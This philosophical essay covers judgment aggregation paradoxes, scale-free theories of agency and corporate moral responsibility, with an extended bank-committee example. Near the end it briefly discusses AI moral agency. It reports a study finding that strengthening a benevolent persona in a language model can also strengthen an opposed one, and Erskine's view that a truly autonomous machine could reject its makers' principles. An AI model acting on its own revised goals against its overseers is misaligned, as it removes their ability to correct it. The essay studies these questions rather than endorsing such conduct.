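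*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who own their company and are considering giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They all think they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice, although each premise has the support of two workers.

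A group's majority positions can also conflict when it votes on them at different meetings. A political party might promise lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, each time by majority vote, and then find in September that most of its members oppose cutting anything else.

How often the problem arises depends on how opinions are spread. If three members answered both premise questions by tossing coins, the group would contradict itself in 6 out of 64 equally likely cases, or about 9% of the time. In a committee of several hundred, suppose 60% accept each premise, independently of the other. Then about 36% accept both, and a contradiction is nearly certain. If 80% accept each premise, about 64% accept both and the problem almost disappears.

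### The impossibility theorem

An obvious response is to look for a better voting rule. List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules can't work. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate statements, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. It assumes that each member's own judgements are:

- *complete*: for every statement on the agenda, the member accepts either it or its negation;
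- *consistent*: the member never accepts both;
- *deductively closed*: the member accepts every statement on the agenda that follows from the ones they already accept.

The aim is a rule that produces group judgements with the same three properties. The theorem requires the rule itself to meet three further conditions:

- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of members' judgements, as long as each member's judgements have the properties above.
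- *Anonymity.* Swapping which member holds which set of judgements never changes the result, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgement on a statement depends only on what the members think of that statement, and it depends on this in the same way for every statement.

No rule can do all of this. The proof is short for a committee of three. In the table, three statements have exactly two supporters each: "she can repay", "the collateral is sound", and "these are not both true". A rule that treats all members alike and all statements alike must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the committee contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it rejects "these are not both true", so by completeness it must accept that both are true. It must then also accept "she can repay" and "the collateral is sound" separately, which contradicts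 its rejection of them.

The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so requiring two-thirds of the votes, or only one-third, wouldn't avoid the impossibility. List and Pettit concede that systematicity is the most controversial of their conditions. Later theorems establish similar impossibilities with other requirements in its place.

### Ways out

A group can escape by giving something up. List and Pettit describe six ways to do this and consider four of them workable.

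The members might happen to disagree in an orderly way. Suppose Clara changes her mind about the warehouse and now thinks that neither condition holds. We can then line the members up as Ana, Ben, Clara, so that on every question those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. When an odd number of people line up like this, the majority's judgements are those of the person in the middle. Here that's Ben, whose views are consistent, so the committee's are too. Discussion may bring members into such an order, but no voting rule can guarantee it.

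The bank could also give up anonymity and let its chair decide. List and Pettit think something like this happens in many companies, where directors have the authority to keep the company's positions coherent unless shareholders revolt.

A third option is to give up completeness. With *k* questions on the agenda, answers backed by majorities larger than (*k* − 1)/*k* never contradict one another. The credit committee has three questions, so each answer would need more than two-thirds of the votes, which means all three members. In the original table, no question gets a unanimous answer, so the furniture maker would get no decision.

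The remaining option, the *premise-based procedure*, gives up systematicity. The committee votes only on whether the furniture maker can repay and whether the collateral is sound, then applies the policy to the results. It accepts both premises, so it lends, although two of its three members would have refused. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) observes that a group can set up this procedure so that the outcome is always consistent and complete.

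The premise-based procedure can also reject a proposal that most members support. In an example from Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), a court must order a retrial if the trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, but a majority votes against each fault, so the court denies the retrial under this procedure.

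The committee could vote only on the conclusion instead. It would refuse the loan without an agreed reason, which is awkward if the applicant or an auditor asks for one. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) rejects this as a general solution because it always leaves some questions open. It also notes that the premise-based procedure can be used only if the agenda divides into premises and conclusions. List and Pettit go further and doubt that there is an objective way to tell which propositions are the premises. For example, Clara might trust her overall sense of which loans go bad more than her ability to value warehouses, and so reason backwards from "don't lend" to the premises.

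The procedure also gives members a reason to misreport their views. If Ben cares mainly about stopping the loan, he can vote that the furniture maker can't repay, although he thinks she can. He and Clara then form a majority against the first premise, and the bank refuses the loan. The committee's record is consistent, but it now contains a judgement about her income that two of the three members believe to be false. If the committee later relies on this record to assess another loan to her, the mistake will affect that decision too. A procedure that guarantees consistency can therefore make a group worse at tracking the facts, which an agent also has to do.

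### Whether the group's judgement is anything over and above its members'

List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgement on a question can depend on more than its members' judgements on that question. In both the original committee and the one in which Clara has changed her mind about the warehouse, Ana votes to lend, and Ben and Clara vote to refuse. Under the premise-based procedure, however, the original committee lends and the other one refuses. So even a complete list of the members' positions on lending would not be enough to work out the bank's position.

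The members' answers to all the questions together, plus the rule for combining them, still determine the group's judgements. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit call this "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise" dependence. It involves nothing mysterious, but a group may hold a view that most of its members reject. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List holds that good social science often has to attribute beliefs and aims to groups, even though group agency has individualistic foundations.

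Their book *Group Agency* makes the stronger claim that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals and cannot be predicted from them. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that this doesn't follow. A group may have to believe what few of its members personally believe, but its belief could still depend in a simple way on some weaker attitude that they have towards the same statement. For example, after losing the vote on the collateral, Ben might accept "we should lend" as the bank's position while privately disagreeing. If Clara does the same, the bank's judgement matches an attitude that all three members have.

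This reply seems right about reducibility, but it is less useful for forecasting, at least in the committee's case, because Ben accepts the loan as the bank's position only after the procedure has produced that result. To predict the bank's decision, an outsider would need the members' views on repayment and collateral, and the rule for combining them. Anyone who had those could calculate the decision, so the claim that one can't predict the group from its members is too strong unless "facts about members" leaves out the rule. In practice, though, a supervisor who asks each member about the loan itself and counts the answers will sometimes get the bank's decision wrong.

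### Theories meant to work at every scale

A committee's set of judgements is the same kind of thing as Ana's, so the five banks could send their committees' judgements to a joint association, which could apply the premise-based procedure again. This provides part of a scale-free theory of agency, but it doesn't yet cover aims, because the policy on when to lend came from outside the vote.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit calls for a theory that treats members and the whole as the same type of object and covers aims as well as beliefs. It should also be able to describe conflicts between levels, including cases in which the whole gains agency at its members' expense. He compares the current state of the subject to the understanding of conflict before game theory, when useful but informal ideas were scattered across books on war, gambling and board games. He sees promise in *active inference*,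 a theory from neuroscience that treats perception, goals and action as matters of belief, because it uses roughly one type of object throughout.

A review posted beneath the essay tries out a formal test of when several agents count as one. Under this test, a choice shows intent only if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best option. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails, or toss a coin. If both toss, each can have intent individually, because tossing is the best option for someone who expects the opponent to exploit any predictable choice. But the pair has no collective intent, because two tosses produce a random mixture of the four possible results, and no set of preferences can rank a mixture above every result in it. If one player chooses heads and the other tails, the pair can have an intent, since someone might want exactly that result.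 So two agents don't automatically form a third under this test, though a pair could pass it by accident.

In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposes treating an agent's goals as smaller agents that look after their own interests and bargain with one another. He thinks companies and countries can be coalitions in a similar sense. His example is the United States, which has balanced the rights of its states against the benefits of central power since its founding.

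Ngo developed the idea further in 2025, partly as an argument against the standard model of a rational agent. In that model, an *expected-utility maximiser* assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome and chooses whatever gives the highest average, weighted by probability. If several such agents form a group that is also an expected-utility maximiser, then under assumptions that many economists find reasonable, a theorem by John Harsanyi implies that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ngo objects that this leaves too few options. Take two agents, Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible, with utility equal to the amount they get. If there are ten cakes and Alice gets *a* of them, the group's utility is

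$$U = w\,a + (1-w)(10-a)$$

where *w* is the weight on Alice. If *w* is above 1/2, the group gives her everything, and if it is below 1/2, Bob gets everything. At exactly 1/2 the group is indifferent between all divisions, so a tiny bribe could tip it either way. No weight makes it prefer five cakes each. Alice and Bob might toss a coin for the lot, but an expected-utility maximiser can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, and whoever loses will be tempted to back out.

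One good reply is that if Alice and Bob really value cake in that way, neither minds risk, and a 50% chance of ten cakes is worth as much to each as five for certain. If each extra cake instead matters less than the last, the weighted sum gives a sensible result. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get and the weights are equal, the group prefers five each. A more general reply is that members should never settle for a deal if another would leave someone better off and nobody worse off. Under standard assumptions, any deal that passes this test maximises some weighted sum, which suggests that a rational coalition would choose such a deal.

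Ngo answers that the reply assumes members are honest and keep their promises. The group can learn what its members want only by asking them, and each member does better by exaggerating. A member who discovers halfway through that they'll get nothing has a strong incentive to leave. He therefore thinks coalitions should adopt procedures that members do best by following, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. For a more complicated agent, he suggests a prediction market to settle beliefs, an auction to decide which plan to carry out, and a vote to settle values.

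For organisations, Ngo's argument is the stronger one. The bank's property and farm divisions will both overstate what they could earn with more capital, and head office cannot directly observe the true figures. But his argument only shows that a weighted sum is a poor way to *build* such a group. A bank with well-designed internal procedures might still behave much as if it were maximising a weighted sum. Ngo himself describes the coalitional approach as speculative.

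### Pooling probabilities

The most developed mathematical version comes from Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and borrow from active inference the idea that an agent gives high probability to what it tries to bring about. A group of agents is then another distribution, which they obtain from its members' distributions by *logarithmic pooling*:

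$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Here P_i(o) is the probability that member i gives to outcome o. The weights β_i are positive numbers that sum to 1, and Z is the number that makes the pooled probabilities sum to 1. With equal weights, the pool multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome, takes the *n*th root and rescales. If any member gives an outcome a probability of zero, its pooled probability is also zero.

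They define a member's welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability that the member gives to it. They chose this because language models learn by maximising the same quantity on their training text. A member gains from joining the group if its expected welfare is higher under the pool than under its own distribution:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_o P(o)\log P_i(o) - \sum_o P_i(o)\log P_i(o) > 0$$

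Lee and colleagues prove that every member of a group can gain at once if there are at least three possible outcomes. We can see how by applying a construction from their paper to two directors deciding on the bank's strategy. Both strongly favour ordinary loans, and each also has a pet project that the other can't stand. The table compares the logarithmic pool with a simple average, using equal weights and natural logarithms.

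| | First director | Second director | Logarithmic pool | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans only | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
| Expand into property | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Expand into farming | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Change in each director's welfare | | | +0.13 | −0.23 |

For the property expansion, the pool takes the square root of 0.100 × 0.001, which is 0.01, and divides it by Z, which is 0.919. The first director's expected welfare is about −0.33 under their own distribution and about −0.20 under the pool, a gain of 0.13. By symmetry, the second director gains the same amount. With the simple average, both lose. Lee and colleagues prove that no weighted average lets any member gain without another losing. Averaging amounts to picking a member at random and doing what that member would have done, so each director faces a considerable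 chance of the other's pet project.

With only two outcomes, such as lending or refusing, mutual gains are impossible even with logarithmic pooling. Suppose one committee member gives lending a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. The pooled probability is about 0.79, so the second member gains 0.08 and the first loses 0.25. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, both lose. Adding a third option, such as a smaller loan, makes mutual gains possible, but for some sets of members no choice of weights benefits them all.

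The size of these gains depends heavily on the definition of welfare. In the strategy example, the first director's welfare counts as improved even though the chance of her pet project drops from 10% to about 1%. It would improve even more, by 0.23, if the bank only ever made ordinary loans. By this measure, a member's welfare always rises when the group shifts probability towards her most probable outcome. This makes sense for a forecaster scored on accuracy, but not for a director who wants the bank to try property one year in ten. Treating probabilities as preferences lets the theory use a single type of object, but it is also the assumption that an organisation is most likely to violate.

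The theory meets Kulveit's demand about types. It also gives consistent results across levels. If a director is herself a pool of competing concerns, pooling those concerns directly with the other directors, with suitable weights, gives the same result as pooling the directors. But Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses, much as a division might profit from a merger that hurts one of its teams.

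They also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of as many different members as one likes. The bank's behaviour is therefore compatible with any number of directors, real or imaginary, and being able to decompose it this way is no evidence that the members exist. Lee and colleagues apply the theory to "personas" inside a language model. They say these personas need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model. They prove that, under certain conditions, strengthening a benevolent persona while keeping the model's overall behaviour nearly unchanged also strengthens an opposed one.

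If the members of the credit committee gave probabilities to the four combinations of good or bad income and good or bad collateral, pooling them would produce a single coherent distribution, and no contradiction could arise. But the contradiction can return once the bank has to act. If the pool gives 0.65 to each premise and 0.4 to both together, a bank that accepts whatever is more likely than not will accept each premise and reject the conclusion.

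### Does any of this predict what organisations do?

The List–Pettit theorem implies that a group whose members' views vary can stay consistent across many connected questions only if its procedures treat some people or some questions specially, or leave some questions open. If a bank has coherent policies and a committee that seems to settle everything by equal vote, an investigator should therefore look for something like a chair who drafts the agenda. The theorem doesn't show which of these methods the bank uses, and it doesn't rule out groups that contradict themselves.

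Scale-free theories have less to offer so far. Ngo's approach in *Coalitional agency* doesn't yet make predictions, though he hopes to formalise it enough that it will. He does link it to a problem the economist Robin Hanson has written about, that organisations "rot" as their departments stop being separable. Ngo points out that a coalition that gives every member a say in every decision is prone to this, so competent coalitions would need clear boundaries between their members' areas. One could check this by comparing firms that consult widely with firms that delegate. A reader of the essay suggested instead that rot comes from members working around the boundaries, and that consulting them more could help. The theory is currently too loose to settle who is right.

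*Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of online working notes, makes a bolder conjecture. It holds that groups of more than about 1,000 people can't communicate well enough to share complicated values, so if they act as agents at all, survival norms displace everything else, because keeping the group in existence is the one aim that everybody can guess the others will accept. The notes mention AI companies that were founded for safety and turned to building more capable systems, and communist states that turned to nationalism. The Japanese builder Kongō Gumi, almost 1,500 years old, is supposed to have escaped this tendency by staying a small family business.

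These examples are weak evidence because they were all picked after the fact. They also fit a simpler explanation. Large organisations that didn't look after their own survival mostly no longer exist, so the survivors would seem preoccupied with survival even if communication had nothing to do with it. The most specific prediction here, that something changes at around 1,000 people, is also not scale-free.

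This leads to an objection to the search for a scale-free theory. Agents' behavior may depend mostly on selection pressure and the resources that computation requires, both of which differ with scale. On this view, an agent's planning horizon depends on how quickly its environment could eliminate it. A company can make ten-year investments if no rival could bankrupt it within ten years. Cooperation likewise extends about as far as the group that selection acts on as a unit, which is why ants mostly cooperate within a colony. A forecaster who wants to know how far ahead the bank plans should then ask how quickly a competitor or a run on deposits could put it out of business, and could ignore how its directors pool their opinions.

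The objection doesn't explain how millions of people have managed to cooperate on a space programme, even though there was never selection among large numbers of nations with such programmes. Explaining this seems to require an account of how people extend values they learnt in small groups to much larger ones. A scale-free theory could also, in principle, include selection pressure as a variable, just as Newton's laws include mass and so apply to both pebbles and planets.

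But none of the proposals above does so. Logarithmic pooling has no term for competition or for the cost of reaching a decision. The coalitional approach explicitly assumes that outside incentives are not the dominant influence on an agent's behaviour, though they may shift its members' bargaining positions. That assumption might be plausible for a person with a secure income, but it is doubtful for a bank with depositors, rivals and a regulator. One could test it by comparing two banks with the same committee rules, only one of which has a government guarantee against failure. If their planning horizons differ as much as those of banks in general, the way members' judgements and aims combine explains little about how far ahead a bank plans.

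## Whether organised groups can be moral agents

A bank can adopt a position that most of its committee rejects. If that position hurts people, committee members may truthfully say that they opposed it. Whether the bank itself is to blame depends on whether an organisation can be a moral agent, which requires more than having aims and information.

### French and the internal decision structure

The modern argument that corporations can be moral agents comes from the philosopher Peter French, in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). French called a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules its *internal decision structure*. As Fourie explains, this structure combines individuals' intentions and acts into a corporate decision.

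The argument relies on the idea that one event can have several true descriptions. When three directors of a bank raise their hands in a board meeting, the same event is, under the bank's rules, the bank's adoption of a lending policy. Raising their hands outside a meeting would not adopt a policy. The reasons also differ between the two descriptions. One director may have voted to please the chair and another to get home early, but the bank adopted the policy to reduce its losses, because that is the reason that counts under its procedures. So the bank has an intention that may not belong to any of the directors.

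French concluded that corporations are full moral persons, with the usual rights and duties. His argument doesn't support this conclusion, because having intentions isn't enough for moral agency. As List (2021) points out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an agent that bears responsibility must also be able to judge its choices as right or wrong.

### Pettit's three conditions

Philip Pettit set out what else is needed in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). An agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

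1. It faces a morally significant choice, in which the options differ in how good or right they are.
2. It can judge the options in those terms, and has access to the evidence it needs to do so.
3. It has the control needed to act on its judgement.

Suppose the bank is considering whether to stop lending to small businesses in a poor district. A previous board wrote the policy for such decisions. The bank withdraws from a district if defaults there are high, checking applicants individually would cost more than it saves, and other lenders will serve the people it turns away. The committee votes on whether each condition is met, and a clerk applies the policy to the results.

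| | Are defaults high? | Are individual checks too costly? | Will others lend? | Withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Clara | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bank | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All three members oppose withdrawing, but each condition has two votes, so the bank withdraws. Clara had attached a note to her vote warning that the other four banks were about to leave the district too, but the bank files such notes unread. The other banks do leave, and over the next year 2,000 owners of sound businesses can't borrow from anyone.

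The bank clearly faced a morally significant choice, but whether it could judge the options is less obvious. Pettit sees no barrier in principle, because a group that can vote on whether defaults are high can also vote on whether a policy is fair. This bank's policy already requires it to ask whether people will be left without credit, and its files contained the relevant evidence. Still, one question in an old policy shows only a limited capacity for moral judgement. The evidence would be stronger if a new complaint, for example that the rule punishes people for their neighbours' defaults, could reach the committee and change the policy.

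It is unclear how a bank can meet the control condition when people carry out everything it does. Pettit answers with an analogy. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, one molecule's impact breaks the glass. But if that molecule had missed, another would have hit instead, and the boiling explains why the flask was going to crack anyway. Similarly, a loan officer types each refusal, and if she had been ill, a colleague would have typed it. The bank's rule controls what happens, although an individual carries it out. The analogy is weaker where staff have discretion. If the officer could have quietly approved sound businesses without getting into trouble, she had more control, and the bank less, than the analogy suggests.

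So the bank meets all three conditions if it has a working process for changing its policies in response to moral complaints. The unread note doesn't excuse the bank. A person who received such a warning and never opened it would be careless, and it is hard to see why a bank should be treated more leniently.

Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, later condensed the argument into a syllogism: corporations are conversable agents, conversable agents are fit to be held responsible for their actions, and therefore corporations are too. List explains that a *conversable* agent can give reasons in reply when we challenge its actions with moral reasons. List cites compliance departments and ethics committees as signs that many organisations qualify, but an ethics committee is weak evidence unless its verdicts sometimes cost the company money.

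List argues that it doesn't matter how an organisation responds to reasons, so long as it does. On this view, a company can be conversable in its own right even though a human being has to listen to the complaint. This seems right for the bank. If only Clara had been persuadable, nothing would have changed, so the 2,000 owners needed a procedure that let her objection count.

In *AI and the future of IR*, a study of agency in international relations, Erskine (2024) gives a somewhat stricter test for what she calls institutional moral agents. A group must have a corporate identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities, a decision-making structure that can reflect on the group's reasons, and ways of turning decisions into action. It must also persist over time and conceive of itself as a unit. Most states, transnational corporations and non-governmental organisations pass. The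 G20 and a "coalition of the willing" formed to fight one war both fail because they lack the formal structure to deliberate and act as a body. If such a coalition did something terrible, Erskine would blame the states in it.

### Whether only individuals act

According to Fourie, H. D. Lewis's view that only individuals bear moral responsibility rested partly on respect for their dignity. Lewis also thought that talk of collective action is at most shorthand for many individual acts. His view was understandable shortly after a war, when blaming a people meant blaming many individuals who had acted very differently.

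The philosopher Virginia Held partly answered Lewis in 1970, arguing that a random collection of people can't be morally responsible but that a collective with a decision procedure can. Lewis may therefore be right about peoples but wrong about banks, which have decision procedures. Blaming the bank also doesn't mean blaming its cashiers.

The claim about shorthand is harder to defend once we write out the bank's decision in full. Three people voted honestly, and each of them opposed the withdrawal. A clerk applied a policy that had seemed sensible when a board, since retired, wrote it. None of these acts is a decision to abandon the district. Lewis could reply that nobody did wrong and the 2,000 owners had bad luck. That is consistent, but it would let an organisation make its wrongs count as bad luck by dividing up its decisions finely enough.

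Manuel Velasquez raised a more technical objection in 1983. He argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that the corporation merely carries out their intentions, although it also shapes those intentions. In 2003 he added a distinction between two kinds of intention. People have *intrinsic* intentions because they have conscious minds in which beliefs and purposes literally exist, whereas groups have only *as-if* intentions. We may describe groups by analogy with people, or the law may require us to treat them as though they had purposes, without either giving them a mind.

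List replies to the point about origins that a member may help cause what the bank does, or even be part of the bank, without being the author of its action. The clerk who applied the policy was a cause of the withdrawal, but it would be strange to say that he decided on it.

List answers the point about as-if intentions with an argument from explanation. Economists and political scientists can't make sense of what firms and states do without attributing aims to them. If we can't explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has the property, just as we do for gravity. This is a good argument against someone who thinks that talk of corporate aims explains nothing. It is less effective against Velasquez, who can agree that economists have to treat the bank as if it had purposes, because as-if purposes would produce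 exactly the same lending decisions. He and List disagree about whether having an intention requires a conscious mind, not about what the bank will do.

### Consciousness and guilt

Some critics think that moral agency requires consciousness, and others that it requires moral emotions in particular. Someone who cannot feel guilt may know the rules and follow them for fear of punishment, yet seem to lack something that a full moral agent has. A bank presumably feels nothing, so it would meet neither requirement.

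In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess allowed that full moral agency might require a capacity for guilt and indignation. They also allowed that the feelings of the staff wouldn't be enough, because the guilt has to belong to the corporation. But they argued that a corporation can have states of its own that play the same role as guilt does in a person.

In the lending case, suppose that an auditor finds Clara's note. The bank acknowledges in its records that it wronged the 2,000 owners. It reopens its branch in the district before any court orders it to, compensates those who lost their businesses, and changes its procedure so that someone reads the notes. The next time a similar warning arrives, the committee delays the vote. We expect guilt to lead to actions like these. If the bank instead published an apology and changed nothing, the apology would be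 insincere. People also sometimes apologise without meaning it, and we can tell in much the same way, from what they do later and when they think nobody is looking.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis about AI systems, Semler (2025) also argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. But she adds that an artificial moral agent without consciousness would differ from humans in morally important ways and could not play certain roles in the moral community. Her reasoning seems to apply to companies too.

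Whether a critic accepts these replies probably depends on what they think blame is for. Blaming a bank is pointless if the aim is to make the wrongdoer feel remorse, but not if the aim is to demand an explanation, repair and better conduct, all of which a bank can provide. Ordinary blame has both aims, so a bank seems to be a proper target for part of what we do when we blame a person. It is reasonable to call the bank morally responsible in this sense, as long as nobody then expects it to feel remorse.

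### Whether blaming the group excuses its members

A practical worry is that if the bank takes the blame, everyone who works there will feel free of it. Erskine quotes the international relations scholar Michael Barnett on "democratizing blame", in which guilty parties blame so many others that their own share shrinks to "a meaningless fraction".

Her reply is that responsibility needn't shrink when agents share it. List explains in more detail what the members remain responsible for. People can answer for a group's action if they knowingly and willingly carried it out, if they authorised it as directors, owners or regulators, or if they designed the organisation that produced it. In the lending case, the clerk carried out the policy but may not have known what it would do. The current board authorised a process in which warnings went unread. Any members who knew this and let it continue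 did wrong, and the bank's guilt doesn't reduce theirs. The retired board designed the policy, and we can ask whether it should have foreseen that three reasonable people could produce a decision none of them wanted.

This answers the worry philosophically, but it is less reassuring as a prediction of what happens after a scandal, because an investigator with a limited budget may pursue a company that will settle rather than a director who will fight the case. Whether penalties for companies lead to fewer penalties for individuals is an empirical question that neither argument addresses.

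Punishing a group can also harm people who don't deserve it. Erskine notes that sanctions against a guilty state risk harming its population directly. Even when punishment doesn't hurt a group's members, it can hurt outsiders who relied on the organisation, an effect known as "overspill". A fine large enough to close the bank would leave its depositors and several other districts without a bank. This is a reason to choose the penalty carefully, for instance by ordering the bank to lend in the district again, but it doesn't show that the bank was innocent.

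### Responsibility gaps

The lending case is an example of a *responsibility gap*. Under Johannes Himmelreich's definition, as List adapts it, a gap occurs when three conditions hold: something that can act, but that we don't treat as responsible, does something; nobody else is fully responsible for it; and a normal human being who did the same thing would have been responsible. A single lender who abandoned the district despite having Clara's note on her desk would plainly be to blame. Because the bank did it instead, there is much less blame to assign if we count only its members.

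Pettit's real example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. The inquiry found that the ferry company's safety procedures were terrible throughout. Yet, as List recounts, after complicated legal proceedings nobody was held responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm, because the proceedings focused on individual guilt and the sloppiness was spread across the whole company. List treats the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as a similar case. NASA's risk assessment failed to identify the danger that cold weather posed to a particular component, and this may have been a failure of the organisation more than of any one engineer.

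List warns against concluding that a company must bear the blame left over after individuals have been assigned their share. A hurricane may cause enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, but it doesn't follow that the hurricane is responsible. A group can fill a gap in responsibility only if it would meet the conditions for responsibility anyway. Otherwise, "the company is to blame" means only that something terrible happened and we can't find the culprit.

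Pettit's second condition, which requires the ability to judge one's options and access to the relevant evidence, has an awkward consequence for cases like the ferry company's. A company run so badly that reports of danger reach nobody and no meeting ever discusses safety arguably lacks that ability, so having worse procedures gives it a better excuse. The ferry company may not have been that bad, but some company could be.

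One response, which List and Pettit have suggested, is that we may hold a group responsible partly in order to make it become responsible, much as parents treat teenagers as slightly more accountable than they are. That is a good reason to impose a penalty, but it implies that the company wasn't fully to blame when the ship sank. Another response is to act earlier. List proposes that society should license powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible, and enough assets or insurance to pay compensation. Then a company with no way of hearing about danger would not be allowed to run ferries, and if one were licensed anyway, the people who licensed and designed it would bear some responsibility.

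Another way to describe these cases uses Semler's distinction between *deontic* moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, and *responsible* moral agents, which can also bear responsibility for their actions. A hopelessly disorganised company might be only a deontic moral agent. It would then have done wrong without being fit for blame, and the gap in responsibility would be real rather than a result of investigators giving up too soon.

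Group responsibility therefore fills the gap when an organisation is reasonably well run. It identifies a body that the 2,000 owners can claim against, and that has money, records and the power to change its own rules. If an organisation can't consider moral reasons, or a collective has no decision procedure, group responsibility labels the gap without filling it.

### Whether a group could be conscious

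Most people on both sides of this debate assume that a bank feels nothing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has questioned this assumption for larger groups. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), he starts from the materialist view that consciousness depends entirely on how matter is organised. Materialists usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens built very differently from us could be. He imagines aliens that look like woolly mammoths and have millions of insects in their heads instead of neurons. If they behaved as intelligently as we do, denying them consciousness because their parts are spread out, or are themselves alive, would look like prejudice. The United States also has parts that exchange huge amounts of information, and it monitors itself, defends its borders and responds to threats. Schwitzgebel argues that materialists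 have no good principle for counting the rabbit and the aliens as conscious but not the country, though he doesn't insist that the country is conscious.

List's argument against group consciousness relies mainly on integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness requires a highly integrated system with massive, fast internal feedback, like that found in the mammalian cortex. Citizens exchange a lot of information, but more slowly and loosely than neurons do. No existing corporation comes close to the required integration either. A conscious collective is perhaps conceivable, as in Ned Block's thought experiment where a vast population simulates a brain, with each person acting as one neuron, but List regards this as science fiction.

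His reply depends on a theory that many neuroscientists dispute, though he thinks rival theories might support the same conclusion. On his view, a group can be responsible without being conscious, but it must be conscious to matter in its own right, that is, to be a moral patient. So a company can have *derivative* rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, because these serve the people who deal with it. But it has no rights for its own sake, contrary to what French's talk of full moral persons suggests.

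Experiments on ordinary speech show a similar split. In *Intuitions about consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about an imaginary Acme Corporation from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Participants found it natural to say that Acme intended to release a product or believed its profits would rise, but gave low ratings to sentences in which it experienced joy or felt pain.

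Later studies complicated this result. Adam Arico (2010) found that saying a company is "feeling upset" sounds odder than saying it is feeling upset about a court ruling. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian (2010) found that people in Hong Kong were more willing than people in the United States to ascribe experiences to groups. Experiments by Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols (2013) suggest that when people ascribe a mental state to a group, they often mean that its members have it. If so, participants who said that Acme believed something may not have been treating it as an agent. A sentence can sound natural without being literally true, so these studies of how people talk can't settle whether French or Velasquez is right. But they do make it risky for either side to appeal to common sense.

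### How far the comparison with AI systems goes

If a company can be a moral agent without being human or conscious, an AI system might be one too. List goes further than most and describes a group agent as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. On this view, corporate responsibility is already an example of AI responsibility.

Responsibility gaps arise for AI systems in a similar way. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the manufacturer of a learning machine can't predict its behaviour and therefore can't be responsible for it. List doubts that unpredictability alone is an excuse, since someone who releases an unpredictable machine chose to do so. But he thinks gaps are possible even if everyone involved was careful. He therefore proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible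 or legal representatives take full responsibility for them. He also considers strict liability, under which an owner pays for any harm whether or not they were at fault.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, objects that requiring AI systems to be moral agents is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking their quality. It also argues that transferring liability to a group fills a gap only where there is an independent justification for holding that group responsible. This seems correct, and it fits List's own warning about the hurricane. If an insurer agrees to pay for the damage a delivery robot causes, the victims are compensated, but the agreement does not make the insurer morally responsible for the damage. A regulator may still reasonably settle for compensation, which is enough for many purposes.

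The comparison fails at several points, some of which List identifies. A company consists of people, so its attitudes depend on theirs in the complicated way that voting paradoxes reveal. An AI system's designers only cause it to exist, and once running it may need no human participation. List compares the designers to the parents of an adult, who made their child what she is but aren't usually responsible for what she does. This independence makes it easier to regard an AI system as a separate agent. But if companies can respond to moral reasons only because their staff can, engineers would have to build that ability into an AI system, which List acknowledges is difficult. However, AI systems might be more likely than companies to be conscious, since future hardware could resemble a brain much more closely than a company does.

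Erskine thinks machines fall short of moral agency mainly because they lack what she calls *reflexive autonomy*. A machine's choices are its own only if it can reflect on the code and goals its makers gave it, and change them for reasons of its own. The Phalanx, a naval weapon that finds and fires at targets without human help, is autonomous in a much weaker sense. No AI system met her standard when she wrote in 2024, whereas states and companies revise their own rules all the time.

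A machine that met Erskine's standard could choose its own principles, so it could also reject ours. Building a moral agent would therefore not guarantee good behaviour. Erskine adds that such a machine would be further outside human society than any institution, because institutions have people in them and depend on social norms. Unlike an institution, a guilty machine would have no innocent members who would be harmed if it were dismantled as punishment, though people who relied on it could still suffer.

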